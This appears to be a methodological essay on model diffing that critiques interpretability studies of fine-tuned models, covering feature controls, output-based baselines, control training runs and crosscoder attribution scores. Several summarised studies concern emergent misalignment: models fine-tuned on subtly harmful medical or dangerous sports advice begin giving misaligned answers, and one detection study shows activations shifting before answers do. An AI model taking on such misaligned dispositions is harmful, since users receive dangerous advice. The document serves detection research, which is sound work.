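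A feature's association with a task can be a very poor guide to whether the model uses it for that task. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) looks for features that PaliGemma 2, a model that answers questions about images, uses to judge where things are. The ten features most strongly associated with spatial questions fired on every such question, but switching them off changed the score by only +0.22 on average. For features found by comparing the model before and after multimodal training, the change was −10.11. Another selection method produced even larger drops, but it also cut performance on general image questions by 24 to 26 per cent, so its features were not specific to spatial questions.

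The control matters as much as the intervention. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) examines features chosen because they predict a model's errors on multiple-choice questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these features scored 0.775, while randomly chosen features scored 0.761. Switching the predictive features changed the output much more than switching the random ones, but it did not correct errors more reliably. The predictive features were also active 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.13 per cent for the random ones. A fair control would use random features that are active about as often as the chosen ones.

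To show that a model uses safety features *more* after training, a researcher has to intervene on the model both before and after training. If switching the features off lowers the refusal rate by 5 points before training and by 20 points after, the model has come to depend on them more. An effect measured only in the tuned model shows that it uses the features, but not that its use of them increased.

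### Whether behaviour changed

A model's output is the most direct evidence for a claim about its behaviour, and a language model can compare outputs without a feature dictionary. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach against a feature-based method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Both methods start from two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

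In the baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers". The feature-based method passes the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has an SAE. The method then selects the SAE features that fire more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and Gemini turns them into hypotheses.

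A judge model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. Frequency $f$ is the proportion of prompts on which one model shows the behaviour more than the other. Accuracy $a$ is the proportion of those prompts on which the model that shows it more matches the hypothesis. Language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it was. The fifth measure, the acceptance rate, is the proportion of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the prompts they were generated from.

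Kempf and colleagues report frequency ($f$) and accuracy ($a$) separately because different pairs of values can give the same combined score, $f(2a - 1)$. A behaviour that appears on 10 per cent of prompts, always in the predicted model, scores 0.1, as does a behaviour that appears on every prompt but in the predicted model only 55 per cent of the time.

The two methods were about equal on accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The baseline's hypotheses were more abstract and usually had a higher acceptance rate. For example, when the researchers compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the baseline produced the hypothesis that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the feature-based method produced the hypothesis that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the proportion of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

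In a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the baseline detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Neither method detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption rarely appeared in its answers.

The result is a good reason to try the simple method first when the question is about behaviour. It doesn't show whether crosscoders are worth the effort, because the features in this comparison came from a third model as it processed the answers, not from the activations of the two models being compared.

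A model's activations can show changes that do not appear in its answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations and the answers shifted together. In Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before answering, the activations shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, but the answers had not changed at 75 per cent and did so only at 90 per cent. With reasoning switched off, the answers shifted steadily too.

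It would therefore have been wrong to infer from the activations that Qwen behaved worse in its default setting, or to infer from its answers that training had not changed the model. When Kaplan's test finds no change in behaviour, it also gives the size of the change it could have missed. A claim that training did not affect safety needs to include this figure too.

### Control training

Differences between a model before and after training include changes that any further training would have caused. To isolate the effect of particular data, researchers can train a second copy of the original model on control data, ideally keeping everything else the same, and compare the two trained models.

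Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, fine-tuned four models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers that GPT-4o wrote to the same prompts. They used three seeds for each model and dataset, which made 24 runs. They then measured how far the activations had moved along seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking.

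In Llama, harmless training moved the activations 72 per cent as far as training on dangerous advice did, and in Qwen it moved them 65 per cent as far. Yet at most 0.46 per cent of answers were misaligned after harmless training, compared with 7.4 to 26.4 per cent after training on dangerous advice. Someone who compared only the original Llama model with the one trained on dangerous advice could easily have attributed the whole shift to that advice.

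With feature counts, the calculation is short. Suppose the original model has 30 safety and 40 code features in a shared dictionary. After safety training it has 60 and 40, and after control training 45 and 40. The ratio of safety to code doubled under safety training, but it also grew 1.5-fold under control training. The extra effect of the safety data is $2/1.5$, or 1.33-fold. The original model's counts cancel, so comparing the two tuned models directly gives the same answer:

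$$\log\frac{60}{40} - \log\frac{45}{40} = \log 1.33$$

This comparison also needs several training runs of each kind, because the result of training the language model varies with the seed. Repeating only the crosscoder training does not measure that variation. In their main experiment, Nghiem and colleagues saved 13 checkpoints from each run but calculated their intervals by resampling whole runs, since checkpoints from the same run are not independent.

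### A worked case: supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (April 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues make claims at nearly every level of the table. They asked why models trained by reinforcement learning on maths often improve at other subjects, while supervised fine-tuning often makes models forget. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 maths problems, one by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers and the other by imitation of full solutions written by a larger model.

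They then trained one crosscoder on the base model and both tuned versions together. Separate crosscoders would not have shown whether the two kinds of training had produced the same new features. For each feature, they calculated a Model Attribution Score for every model $m$:

$$\text{MAS}_m = \frac{\lVert d^{\,m}\rVert_1}{\lVert d^{\,\text{base}}\rVert_1 + \lVert d^{\,\text{SFT}}\rVert_1 + \lVert d^{\,\text{RL}}\rVert_1}$$

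Here $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the feature's direction for that model. The three scores sum to one, so they are themselves a composition. A feature with lengths 0, 1 and 1, which both kinds of training created, scores 0, 0.5 and 0.5. A feature with lengths 1, 2 and 1, which supervised fine-tuning doubled, scores 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Both have a supervised score of 0.5, so they fall in the same place on a histogram of that score.

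Shi and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning produced "a substantial number" of features strongly attributed to it, while reinforcement learning produced far fewer. They give histograms instead of counts, so the size of the difference is unclear. The same pattern appeared in separate two-model crosscoders, including a pair for Llama 3.1 8B. Agreement across three starting models is decent evidence that these two training recipes leave different mixes of shared and model-specific features. The crosscoders' L1 penalty may exaggerate the gap, because Minder and colleagues showed that it can make shared features look exclusive to one model.

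A claim about timing has weaker support. Shi and colleagues listed the 50 most model-specific features at each of five checkpoints. The lists overlapped heavily under supervised fine-tuning but hardly at all under reinforcement learning until late in training. They interpret the low overlap as continuing reorganisation. But each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and if reinforcement learning produces few extreme scores, the top 50 are nearly tied, so small random differences could reshuffle them.

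#### The interventions

To find features behind the wider improvement, they collected questions from five non-maths benchmarks that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. They kept the features that were more active in the latter model on all five, which left 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. They then switched these features off in the reinforcement-learning model and amplified them in the base model. The table gives the change in the percentage of such questions answered correctly:

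| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, switched off | Qwen3-4B, amplified | Qwen2.5-7B, switched off | Qwen2.5-7B, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA (not used to find the features) | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
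| PIQA (not used to find the features) | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

The effects on two new benchmarks are encouraging, but the choice of questions makes all these numbers hard to interpret. The reinforcement-learning model starts at 100 per cent and the base model at zero, so any disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. If amplifying the features just made the base model guess, it would get about 25 per cent right on questions with four options, and many of the gains are close to that. Shi and colleagues report no random-feature control. Repeating the test with random features, and on all the questions, would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen features.

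#### How far the evidence reaches

The claims about behaviour don't depend on features, because the researchers tested the models directly. Qwen3-4B scored 20.1 per cent on CommonsenseQA before training, 50.5 per cent after reinforcement learning and 19.6 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6, 76.1 and 30.1 per cent respectively. For Qwen2.5-7B, the advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning on this benchmark came from avoiding forgetting, not from learning anything new.

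Shi and colleagues go too far when they write that the differences can be attributed "solely to the training paradigms". The supervised model also learned from a stronger model's solutions, and its learning rate was 50 times higher. A higher learning rate usually moves a model further from its starting point, which could by itself produce more model-specific features. The paper also reports no repeat training runs. Its evidence supports a difference between two particular training recipes. Isolating the effect of the training method would take further runs, such as supervised fine-tuning at several learning rates or on the model's own correct solutions.

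### When shares are the right quantity

Some questions are about shares, and the share of firings is the natural way to describe how a TopK dictionary divides its active slots. A fixed budget can also affect training. Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a penalty on features that had been inactive in the original model. Because their dictionary always keeps the same number of features active, penalizing new ones pushes the model to reuse old ones.

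Sometimes the limit is in the model itself, because each layer has a fixed number of dimensions. A model that learns one task after another has to represent them all in those same dimensions. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) suggests using crosscoders to track how such a model allocates its capacity. If a later task takes over capacity that an earlier one had used, it is accurate to say that the later task gained capacity at the expense of the earlier one.

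Shares are also better than raw counts when the totals differ for reasons unrelated to the models. A dictionary of 262,000 features will usually contain more safety features than one of 16,000, so comparing the two counts would be pointless. Shares are also easy to read, since "a fifth of the new features concern safety" makes sense to someone who doesn't know what a centred log-ratio is.

This defence works for claims about the mix of feature categories, or about how something divides a budget that is fixed for both models. If the researcher fixed the budget, the defence doesn't work for claims about what the model gained or lost.

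### Reporting a comparison

A report on the SimPO lists that stays within its evidence could read as follows:

The crosscoder for the instruction-tuned model found 112 labelled features that the pretrained model lacked. Of these, 18 concerned safety (16 per cent) and 32 concerned specialised capabilities (29 per cent). The crosscoder for the SimPO model found 89, of which 19 concerned safety (21 per cent) and 21 concerned specialised capabilities (24 per cent). The ratio of safety to specialised features was 1.6 times as high on the SimPO list (a log-ratio difference of 0.475), with a 95 per cent interval from 0.7 to 3.8 if features are independent. Most of the difference arises because the SimPO list has 11 fewer specialised features; it has only one more safety feature. Each list comes from a single run of a separate crosscoder, so the interval leaves out variation between runs. The data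 are compatible with no change in the ratio, and they don't show whether SimPO made the model safer.
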